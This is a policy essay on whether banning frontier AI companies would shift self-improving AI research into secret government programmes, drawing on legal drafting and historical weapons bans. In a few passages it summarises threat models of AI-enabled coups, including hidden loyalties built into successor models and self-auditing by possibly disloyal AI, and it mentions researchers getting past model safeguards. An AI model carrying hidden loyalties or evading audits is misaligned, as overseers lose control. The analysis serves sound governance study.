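The research organisation Forethought makes the most careful case against merging the companies in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Its best guess is that a merger is "probably net bad", but it stresses its uncertainty. Much depends on China. Pooling the West's chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to stop. But China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, and by trying harder to steal American models or slow the merged project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also use up any time gained by pooling chips.

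Even with a comfortable lead, the project might not pause to work on safety. Politicians who create a project to beat China will find it hard to explain why it should pause. Aschenbrenner's own essay illustrates the problem, since he wants a government project both to spend time on safety and to "win the race against the authoritarian powers". A strong board might resist that pressure, but having the legal power to stop the project does not guarantee that the board would use it.

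The security argument is also weaker than it looks. A single project would be easier to guard than several, but it would be a more attractive target. The government could instead help several companies protect themselves, or require them to do so. Forethought adds that competitors, unlike a monopoly, have reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

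Forethought's main worry is concentrated power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that seizing a country has always required many people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove that need. Automated AI research increases this risk. Once AI systems have replaced most of a project's researchers, its leader could order the systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, with few people left to refuse or to tell anyone. Those models could then pass the loyalty on to their successors.

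If several developers were at a similar level, they would have the skill to inspect each other's models, and the military could use one company's systems to monitor another's. A single project far ahead of the rest would have to audit itself, possibly with AI that was already disloyal, and the government and military would depend on it as their only supplier. Forethought illustrates this with a fictional "Project Prometheus", whose director gradually replaces his staff with obedient AI and eventually surrounds the White House with robots.

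The scenario is fiction, and the argument rests on reasoning about incentives, since nobody has built AI that could do this. The argument also applies to private companies. Aschenbrenner feared a coup by a chief executive, and Forethought agrees that one could happen. They disagree about whether the restraints on a government would survive once it controlled the only advanced AI. Forethought notes that policy sets the checks on a monopoly, so its leaders could drop them, whereas a company that stops selling its best models loses customers to a competitor. It therefore recommends that any central project rely on private partners, let several organisations sell access to its models, and answer to legislators, courts and preferably allied governments.

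This gives the displacement argument more support than its advocates usually claim. They tend to discuss accidents that nobody outside would notice, but a small classified programme with automated researchers and no domestic competitor would also suit someone who wanted to misuse it.

As a compromise, several governments could share a project and watch each other. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) prefers a US-led partnership of allies to a purely national project. The author expects other states to respond to a national project by racing, and thinks a partnership of democracies would be more legitimate. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also examines collaboration between governments, but the work is unfinished and Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue it. A partnership that excluded China could still provoke a race.

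MIRI researchers reject a national project for a different reason. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rated the danger in several possible futures, including these:

| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse by malicious or careless people | War between great powers | Lasting bad outcome, such as global dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
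| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |

The ratings are the authors' judgements, and they favour the halt. In their view, a government takeover would keep dangerous models away from terrorists but make war and dictatorship more likely, and it would not make the AI easier to control. Aschenbrenner would dispute the point about control, because he expected a merged project to have more time for safety. The low risk ratings for a halt also apply only if countries achieve one and keep to it.

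### Where the positions disagree

Those who oppose a company ban because of displacement, those who want a general ban and those who want a state project disagree on several matters of fact:

- Whether governments would keep to a ban that bound them, and whether others would catch the ones that cheated.
- How far a state could get without the companies. If it could do very little, even a company ban would delay the research substantially.
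- Whether a state project would really pause when its safety tests looked bad.
- Whether China would speed up in response to an American project, or slow down if the United States stopped.
- How likely advanced AI is to escape control. MIRI regards this as the default outcome with anything like present methods, while the authors of Forethought's paper on a single project put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%.

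They would still disagree about some things if they had all the answers:

- How much extra risk of dictatorship is worth accepting to lower the risk of extinction.
- Whether it matters which country gets there first, or only that nobody gets there before it is safe.
- How long people should wait for the benefits of more advanced AI, which under MIRI's plan could mean decades.
- Whether the public is entitled to know about research that could endanger everyone, even if a secret laboratory would do it more safely.

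## Whether a ban would bind governments, and what states did after earlier bans

Both sides of the argument about displacement tend to assume that governments would continue the research after companies had to stop. That would require a ban that doesn't cover governments or fails to restrain them, and a government that chooses to continue. The first condition depends mostly on how lawmakers write the ban. For the second, there is some evidence from how governments responded to earlier bans on nuclear and biological research.

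### The word "person" in American law

Reason reports that the Sanders–Casar bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) binds any "person", while the summary that Sanders and Casar released uses the broader phrase "person or entity". In ordinary English, a federal agency is an entity but not a person. An American court would similarly presume that "person" excludes federal agencies unless the bill's definition of the word lists them.

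The Supreme Court restated this presumption in Return Mail v. Postal Service (2019). Return Mail, a company, held a patent on a method for processing undeliverable post. The Postal Service asked the Patent Office to cancel the patent through a procedure open to any "person" other than the patent's owner. The Court ruled, six to three, that the Postal Service could not use the procedure. Congress's default definition of "person" for federal statutes covers individuals and many kinds of private organisation but doesn't mention the government, and the Court required some positive sign, in the text or its context, that Congress had meant to include it. In this case the presumption denied an agency a benefit, but it applies at least as strongly to restrictions, since courts first developed it to keep general laws from restricting the sovereign by accident.

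Context can override the presumption. In Nardone v. United States (1937), the Supreme Court held that a statute under which "no person" could intercept and divulge a phone call applied to federal agents too. But in 1940 President Roosevelt told his attorney general that the Court could not have meant its ruling to cover grave matters of national defence, and authorised wiretaps of suspected spies and subversives. The Justice Department reasoned that agents broke the law only if they both intercepted a call and disclosed it, and that sharing its contents within the government was not disclosure. Federal wiretapping for national security continued on that basis for decades.

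A court reading S. 5493 would find evidence both for and against applying it to the government, but most of it suggests that the bill is aimed at companies. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes rules under which firms would submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, which a classified model never reaches. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would stop during the initial pause, and that any company building or selling advanced AI would afterwards need a charter from the new department. The sponsors' summary also counts a system as superintelligent if it could overthrow or undermine the US government, so they seem to have seen the government more as a possible victim of the technology than as a developer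 of it.

On the other side, the bill aims to prevent something that would be just as dangerous in an Army laboratory. A judge might find it odd if a permanent ban on a threat to humanity left the Pentagon free to build it. But applying the bill to agencies would also have an odd result. One of the bill's warning traits is the ability to help design nuclear weapons, so a nuclear weapons laboratory could not lawfully possess a model that was good at its main work. Courts are reluctant to conclude that Congress did something so drastic without saying so outright.

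Roll Call's report mentions no exemption for defence or intelligence work. If the presumption applies, agencies would have little need for one to cover their own staff, but might need one for contractors. Private organisations run most of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos, and a contractor is plainly a "person". A bill that didn't mention the government could leave an agency free to do the research itself but expose the companies it hired to prosecution. That would be a serious obstacle for a state programme, but not a reliable one, because contractors could argue that they were acting on the government's authority, and the prosecutors who would have to charge them work for the president who approved the programme.

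Congress usually settles whether a ban binds government agencies with a sentence in the statute. The federal ban on new machine guns applies to any "person" but exempts federal and state agencies, along with anyone acting under their authority. The main federal law against computer hacking exempts lawfully authorised intelligence activity. Congress was much stricter about chemical weapons, which federal agencies may keep only until they destroy them. A general ban on RSI could therefore bind federal agencies without novel drafting if it defined "person" to include them and did not exempt them elsewhere.

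Another Senate bill suggests how differently lawmakers can treat companies and the state. S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would make developers of advanced AI submit their systems to a federal testing programme. It too defines a developer as a "person", and it would not bind the state. Under the text on congress.wiki, the programme would also draw up options for the government, "including potential nationalization", in case superintelligence seems likely to arise.

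Even a clearly worded statute would depend on the executive to apply it to its own programmes. President Trump said at the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States would keep its lead over China, according to Roll Call. An administration with that view would probably ask for an exemption before signing a ban, or look for a narrow reading of the law afterwards. Congress has one stronger tool, refusing funding, but it can use it only against programmes it knows about.

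### Britain and Europe

British courts apply a similar rule. An Act of Parliament binds the Crown only if it does so expressly or by necessary implication. Paul Black, a prisoner who objected to other inmates' smoke, brought a case that reached the UK Supreme Court in 2017. The Court held that the ban on smoking in enclosed public places did not bind the Crown and so did not apply in state-run prisons, although the judges thought there might be good reasons to extend it to them.

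ControlAI's superintelligence bill, drafted with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, avoids the problem by expressly binding the Crown, so a British military laboratory could not claim to be exempt because the law didn't mention it. How much this achieves depends on enforcement. Older British laws that bind the Crown often don't allow it to be prosecuted. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, for example, a government department has the same duties as a private employer but can't be convicted of breaching them, although an individual civil servant can. For secret research, the liability of individuals may matter more than that of the department.

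The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't apply to systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity" involved, so it covers defence contractors as well as armies. If someone later uses a military system for ordinary policing, the Act applies to that use. The EU had little choice about part of this exclusion, because its founding treaties leave national security to the member states. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence, and it lets its parties exempt activities that protect national security.

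The EU AI Act mostly regulates uses and products and does not ban frontier research, but it shows what legislators do by default. Among the measures discussed here, only the British bill clearly binds the government that would enforce it, and that bill is unlikely to pass.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The United States once banned private work on a dangerous technology while the government continued its own. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all the fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that could produce it. The act barred patents on atomic weapons. It also made information about making weapons or fissionable material secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside the government, and a person who passed it on in order to harm the United States could face execution.

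The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined "person" to include the United States and all its agencies, but not the Atomic Energy Commission. Its restrictions on persons therefore bound everyone, including the Army, except the agency that was supposed to do the work. Companies lost the right to act on their own account but stayed in the field as contractors. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, and the University of California ran Los Alamos.

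Only domestic bodies oversaw the Commission. A joint committee of Congress had a right to know what it was doing, and a panel of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer advised it. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the panel recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Most of its members thought the weapon should never be built, because its power had no natural limit and it could serve as a tool of genocide. Three of the five commissioners agreed. The chairman of the congressional committee, Brien McMahon, who had sponsored the 1946 Act, lobbied hard for the bomb, and at the end of January 1950 Truman announced that work would go ahead. Truman overrode the written objections of the advisers with the most technical knowledge because he and McMahon were more worried about the Soviet Union.

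Truman had announced the American hydrogen bomb programme, though the work itself was classified. In November 1952 the United States tested a device of about 10 megatons, roughly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that used some fusion nine months later, and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, about three years after the equivalent American test. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited, since its ordinary atomic weapons would have kept it ahead. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, doubted that American restraint would have changed anything in Moscow. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken it for either a trick or a sign of weakness. York and Sakharov can both be right,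 since waiting might have been safe for the United States even if it had no effect on the Soviet programme.

The Act did not cause the hydrogen bomb. Nuclear weapons research was already a secret state programme when Congress passed it, Edward Teller and others had discussed a fusion weapon during the war, and no company was trying to build one. The case supports the premise that a state will continue with a capability it has forbidden to everyone else, but not the further claim that the prohibition moved the work to the state.

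The Act may have encouraged an ally, Britain, to start a secret programme of its own. British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to go on sharing the results, but the Act cut Britain off. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb, which Britain tested in 1952. They might well have done so without the Act, because some of them wanted Britain to have its own weapon whatever the Americans did. Still, this is the closest the case comes to showing that a ban moved research elsewhere.

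### Nixon gives up biological weapons

By the late 1960s the United States had been preparing for biological war for a quarter of a century. It had a research centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, and stocks of several agents that could kill or disable people. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the stocks destroyed, and limited research to defence, such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the order to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

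Nixon's order bound only his own government. No treaty yet required it, no statute enforced it, and foreign inspectors had no right to check compliance. The Army still destroyed the stocks by 1973, and part of Fort Detrick became a cancer research centre. The Soviet Union had made no matching promise when Nixon acted, so this was a rare case of a great power giving up a whole class of weapon unilaterally.

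Nixon gave up little that his advisers valued. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side. The United States could already deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive capability, but Defense Secretary Melvin Laird favoured ending the programme. Some scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, also argued that because biological weapons were potentially cheap, every American advance risked showing poorer states how to threaten the United States. The United States was already ahead in expensive weapons, so it had good reason not to develop a cheap one that other countries could copy.

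That last argument could apply to RSI, because a finished model is far easier to copy than to create. Officials who expect rivals to steal whatever they build might prefer that nobody build it. The rest of the case applies poorly, because in 1969 the military expected little from the weapon it was giving up, whereas many officials now expect AI to decide the balance of power.

Compliance was also imperfect. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept about eleven grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, and a little cobra venom. A CIA chemist testified that he had decided to keep the toxin, and the committee found no order from above to do so. Keeping leftover toxin in a storeroom is far from continuing a weapons programme, but it happened despite a president's direct order, and the CIA's director learned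 of it only five years later.

The exception for defensive research proved to be a wider gap. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that a Pentagon agency had used equipment anyone could buy to assemble a small plant that could make germs. Officials considered both projects defensive because they were meant to show what an enemy could do. Some arms control specialists thought they came close to breaking the 1972 treaty that had turned Nixon's policy into international law. A ban on RSI that exempts safety research would have the same problem in a secret laboratory, because staff could build a self-improving system to study the threat from one, and no outsider could dispute that this was safety research.

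### The Soviet Union and Biopreparat

The treaty was the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened it for signature in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. It was a general ban, because it binds the states themselves and also requires them to stop such work on their territory.

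The Biological Weapons Convention has almost no means of checking compliance. Members do not inspect one another's laboratories. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. An early British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the final text dropped this provision. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons and did not think verification important enough to hold out for inspections. After an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States suspected a violation and made diplomatic protests, but no inspection followed.

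Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme as they joined the treaty banning such weapons. They already had military laboratories, whose work went back to the 1920s. In 1973 and 1974 they added Biopreparat, a large organisation that was officially a civilian maker of vaccines and other medical products. Its weapons work stayed largely hidden until one of its directors defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, who was its deputy head before he left for the United States, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that Biopreparat had more than 30,000 employees at its peak.

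Most of the leadership's records on why it did this are still closed, so historians rely on accounts from former participants, which suggest several motives that reinforced one another. One was the wish to rebuild Soviet genetics, which had been badly damaged when Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected the existence of genes. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that the new molecular biology could produce weapons no enemy had a defence against. The military money that followed also paid for modern laboratories, which many of his colleagues wanted for their own sake.

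Distrust was another reason the Soviet programme continued. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues believed the United States had kept a secret programme and that Nixon's announcement was a deception. American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the Federal Bureau of Investigation had used double agents to pass Moscow false reports of continuing American work on biological weapons. Without inspections, Soviet officials had no good way to confirm that the Americans had stopped.

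It is hard to identify what the Soviet state gained from its biological weapons programme. Its scientists produced more dangerous strains and built factories that could make anthrax by the ton. But the weapons could not deter anyone because the government denied they existed, and the Soviet Union never used them in a war. They would have had military value only in a conflict that both sides expected to go nuclear. The programme cost a great deal, and its discovery damaged Moscow's credibility in arms control for years. But Soviet leaders acted on what they expected to gain, and a government deciding whether to continue with RSI would do the same.

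The convention mostly failed to stop a Soviet programme that was already under way, rather than causing it. The older military laboratories existed before the ban, and Ovchinnikov's argument for new weapons didn't depend on a treaty. The ban did change how the programme was run. Because the work was now illegal, it needed a civilian cover and tighter secrecy, and the scientists doing it could not discuss its dangers with colleagues abroad. A rival's withdrawal may also have made the field more attractive, since whoever stayed would be alone in it. People fear that China would react this way if the United States stopped RSI research, and the Soviet case is reasonable evidence that it can happen. It is also evidence of what can happen under a treaty without inspections, which is why MIRI's draft treaty includes them.

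### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s American biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might give a common gut bacterium a gene that made a toxin or caused cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses.

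The letter had no legal force. It worked because few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and many of the most prominent had signed. As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause until February 1975, when about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. Companies that took no federal money were exempt, though most said they would follow the rules. Congress considered several bills to extend the rules to industry but passed none.

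Berg and his colleagues were thinking about accidents, and the organisers at Asilomar deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda, partly because the new convention seemed to have dealt with them. A small group of Soviet scientists attended. Meanwhile, in the Soviet Union, Biopreparat was setting up laboratories to do some of the research the letter had asked scientists not to do, for military purposes. Over the following years, its staff engineered plague and anthrax bacteria to resist the antibiotics used to treat them. Progress was slower than Ovchinnikov had promised. Igor Domaradsky, a microbiologist who helped to lead the work, writes in his memoirs that adding resistance tended to reduce the bacteria's virulence, which his team then had to spend years restoring.

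The pause did not cause the new Soviet programme, because Soviet leaders had decided to build it before Berg's letter appeared. They would have wanted the technique whether or not Americans paused for seven months, and they could adopt it because its inventors had published it. A longer pause would have left Soviet scientists with fewer foreign papers to learn from, which might have slowed the weapons programme a little. A ban on company research could likewise slow secret AI laboratories if they depend on what companies publish, though the leading companies already keep most of their best methods to themselves.

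Of the four cases, the pause is the closest to what many AI researchers would like, which is for a small expert community to stop voluntarily, work out safety rules and then resume. It succeeded against the danger that the scientists who called for it had in mind, but it had no effect on a state that wanted the dangerous result, and nobody at Asilomar had any way to find out that such a state existed.

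### How much four cases can show

By a simple count, states continued in three of the four cases. Even in a random sample, that result would be statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and these cases were not chosen at random. People remember Biopreparat because it was shocking and came to light. Governments that quietly obeyed a ban are easy to overlook, while covert programmes that were never discovered can't be counted, so the selection could distort the rate in either direction. The two Soviet cases are also effectively one, since the same programme ignored both the convention and the pause.

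These cases suggest that a government's choice to stop or continue depends mainly on how valuable it thinks the capability is and whether it believes its rivals have stopped. Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb, which he expected to matter enormously, and he knew that a rival was working on nuclear weapons. Soviet officials continued their biological weapons programme because they expected a great deal from engineered germs and believed that the Americans were cheating. Nixon ended the American programme, expecting little from biological weapons and having nuclear weapons as a substitute. The legal form of the ban seems to have mattered less, since the Soviet Union violated a binding treaty while the American military complied almost completely with an order that Nixon could have withdrawn at any time.

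By that standard, states are unlikely to give up RSI. Trump speaks of superintelligence as the prize in a race, much as Truman's advisers spoke of the hydrogen bomb, and neither Washington nor Beijing can yet confirm that the other has stopped. Both governments therefore seem likely to continue the research if companies are barred from it. These cases offer little guidance on smaller countries. The two governments might stop if their officials came to share Alex Sobel's view that superintelligence threatens whoever builds it, because they would then see it much as Nixon saw germ weapons.

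The claim that a ban *creates* the secret programme has much less support. In all four cases the state was already in the field or had decided to enter it for other reasons. The displacement argument describes a large private industry that the law shuts down and the state then absorbs, and none of the four cases began that way. In 1946, for example, there was no private nuclear weapons industry to displace. The leading AI companies today, by contrast, have the best models and most of the specialists, and a ban would free those specialists to work for someone else.

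One episode outside the four does look like displacement. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began Total Information Awareness, a project to search huge quantities of personal data for signs of terrorist plots. DARPA was fairly open about the project, and the publicity caused an outcry. In 2003 Congress cut off its funding, but the same law allowed spending on counterterrorism data tools described in a classified annex. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that key parts of the project had moved, under new names, to a research office at the NSA, where the public could no longer debate them.

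Here the ban did change where the work happened, and Congress itself arranged this through an exception that most voters never heard of. The project had belonged to the government from the start, so the case doesn't show that a state would take over research from companies. But it is a warning for anyone drafting a ban on RSI, because a bill can look like a general ban in its published text while a classified annex to a spending law lets selected agencies continue.

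## Whether a government could carry on without the companies

An exemption like the one in that classified annex would permit an agency to continue RSI research, but it would still need chips, researchers and a strong model to start from. Companies had most of these in 2026.

This would hold a government back less if it only had to keep going than if it had to match the companies' pace. A small state laboratory falls further behind every month while the companies work at full speed. But if a ban stopped them, the laboratory would only have to improve slightly on the last company model to have the most capable model in the country, and perhaps in the world.

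### Chips

Companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% by 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a paper from the research institute Epoch AI. Governments and universities together had less than 20% by then. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of company clusters has grown 2.7-fold a year, against 1.8-fold for public ones. At those rates, the public share would fall to about a tenth by 2027.

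By the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of all AI computing power, by Epoch AI's count. These figures don't show how much the US government owns, because Epoch AI groups the national laboratories with many smaller owners. Other governments back "sovereign AI" projects, which made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of those projects' chips too.

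The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories, has the best-documented government computers in the United States. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) puts their capacity at more than 4 × 10²¹ low-precision operations a second, on about 230 megawatts of power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips, on 1.9 gigawatts. At the same ratio of chips to power, the department's machines would equal roughly 210,000 H100s. That is about a third of the computing capacity used by SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers Epoch studied, and 3% of the total for all five.

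This estimate is rough, since newer chips do more per watt and the machines are also needed for other work, such as simulating nuclear weapons. But it is still a useful amount of computing. Epoch says a developer with a million H100 equivalents could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once, so the department could probably do several.

A government could buy more. The US government publishes its intelligence budget as two totals, one for the National Intelligence Program, which funds agencies such as the CIA, and one for the Military Intelligence Program. Congress appropriated $73.3 billion for the first in fiscal year 2025 (ODNI, *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program*, 2025). The second received $30.9 billion for 2026 (Newsroom America, *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program*, 2026).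 For 2027 the administration has requested increases to $81.9 billion for the first (ODNI, *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program*, 2026) and $50 billion for the second (Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*).

The two intelligence budget requests total $131.9 billion, which has to cover satellites, spies and salaries. Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned as much as $740 billion, Fortune reported in October. So the intelligence agencies could not match the companies' spending even if they put their entire budget into chips.

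Keeping a small programme going is much cheaper. Epoch estimates OpenAI's 2026 computing commitment at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. That implies around $17 billion in 2025, when its fleet averaged something like a million H100 equivalents. At that price, 50,000 H100 equivalents would cost about $850 million a year, or 1% of the National Intelligence Program's budget.

A ban might also make chips easier to get. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, and if the law stopped them training better models, their cloud providers would want other customers. Some of these providers already serve intelligence agencies. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, including at the secret and top secret levels, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts. At OpenAI's ratio of computing to power,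 that would run about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, as many as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. The US government may therefore soon have frontier-scale computing for classified work, though in data centres owned by Amazon.

### People

Nobody has a good count of the people who can advance frontier AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands to tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, but a single project needs far fewer. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 lists about 280 contributors and DeepSeek's paper on R1 lists about 200, and many of them worked on things like infrastructure rather than new ideas. Most of the relevant people work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and a handful of Chinese companies, and others work in universities. The US national laboratories employ many experts in running supercomputers, but few people who have trained a leading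 language model.

An American agency would find it hard to hire a few hundred of these researchers. Ordinary federal salaries stop at around $200,000, far below what the companies pay, though a contractor such as the one that runs Los Alamos can offer more. A security clearance also normally requires US citizenship. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that of the leading AI researchers working in the United States in 2022, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in America. Some of the immigrants among them have since become citizens, but a classified laboratory would still have to turn away a good part of the people who built the companies' models.

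Automated research makes this easier. If AI does a fraction *f* of a laboratory's work and people do the rest at their old speed, each person's output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). At the 26% that Anthropic reported for August 2026, a hundred people could do the work of 135. At 90%, they could do the work of a thousand. These estimates are generous, because the formula assumes that the AI's work is never held up by the human share. A state laboratory would have fewer people to persuade, vet and pay, but it would still need some of the best ones, because in late 2026 the human share was mostly ideas and strategy, the top rungs of the Georgetown ladder.

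### Existing models

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Producing them takes months and a huge number of chips, but anyone with access can copy them in hours or less. A government laboratory that had the weights of the last model companies trained before the ban could immediately use that model for AI research and train it further. Without the weights, the laboratory would first have to work out methods that companies have mostly stopped publishing and repeat the training.

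A government could also download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights. In late 2026 the best of these were Chinese and some months behind the leading American models. An American agency might not trust a Chinese model, but a government that used one would start only months behind, even without help from any company.

The US government already has some access to better models. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and that June Anthropic released versions of Claude for national security agencies to use in classified settings. A contract can forbid an agency to copy a model's weights or train a successor from them, but once the weights are on a government machine, the contract is the main obstacle. To build the next model, staff would want more than the weights. They would also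 want the training code, the data and the people who know why the last attempt failed.

### How the US government could obtain them

Contracts are the simplest way for a government to get what it needs from the companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security uses. If a ban allowed contracting, a larger agreement of the same kind could cover computing, staff and model weights.

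If a company refused, the government might turn to the Defense Production Act of 1950, most of which Congress has to renew periodically. The act lets the president make companies accept national defence contracts and put them ahead of other customers, and gives him some power to allocate scarce materials and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the government could use these powers to take so much computing power that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model, which would resemble nationalisation without a formal takeover. The act's wording seems to allow this, but people disagree about whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. An order for computing time looks fairly close to the law's usual purpose, much closer than an order to hand over weights or to build a kind of model the company doesn't sell.

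In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to remove the company's limits on military use of Claude. It had also threatened to label Anthropic a security risk. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first treated Claude as essential and the second treated it as dangerous. In March the Pentagon carried out the second, declaring the company a "supply chain risk" (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

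Outright nationalisation would probably need an act of Congress. President Wilson took over the railways in 1917 under a statute passed the year before. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without such a statute, the Supreme Court made him give them back. The Constitution also requires fair compensation, which for a company like Alphabet would be trillions of dollars. Partial ownership is cheaper, and in August 2025 the government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for subsidies. Whether the government owned all or part of a laboratory, its researchers could still resign.

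### What it did in June 2026

President Trump signed two directives on advanced AI in the first week of June. In the first, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he attributed the American lead to the "enormous talent and innovation of our AI industry". The order told agencies to design, by 1 August, a framework for developers to work with the government before releasing a model. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) stresses that the framework is voluntary. A developer that takes part gives the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners get it. A draft in May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

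The second, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), followed three days later. Its main aim is to speed up military and intelligence agencies' use of advanced AI while protecting frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes deeper partnerships with AI companies as the way to speed up that use. The memorandum also directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026).

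Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the two directives as a more cautious, "custodial" approach. They make the state a privileged and demanding customer, and neither sets up a state laboratory to replace the companies. But the memorandum calls for high-security computing facilities and a reserve of outside AI experts. A state programme would need both, whatever their current purpose.

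The government went further on 12 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Rasser reports that researchers at Amazon had apparently found a way round the models' safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 30 June.

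The legal basis was doubtful. The government relied on export control law, but when a foreigner uses a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. One Anthropic customer sued. Even so, the models stayed off for more than two weeks because of a letter that, Anthropic said, gave no details of the security concern. The episode is good evidence that the government can stop a company quickly, but much weaker evidence that it could do the company's work, because switching off a model doesn't require chips or researchers.

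### Known American programmes

The largest public programme is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) puts it at $5 billion, a tenth of OpenAI's computing commitment for 2026 alone. The founding order, quoted in *The Genesis Mission* (Lockwood), includes training "scientific foundation models" on federal data and computers able to support "large-scale model training". According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, the mission's software will run on both classified and open systems.

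So far most of the work applies AI to other sciences. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" for projects such as simulating a fusion device, designing enzymes and mapping underground heat. These projects don't help anyone build a better AI model, though another, to design rugged microchips, comes a little closer to doing so.

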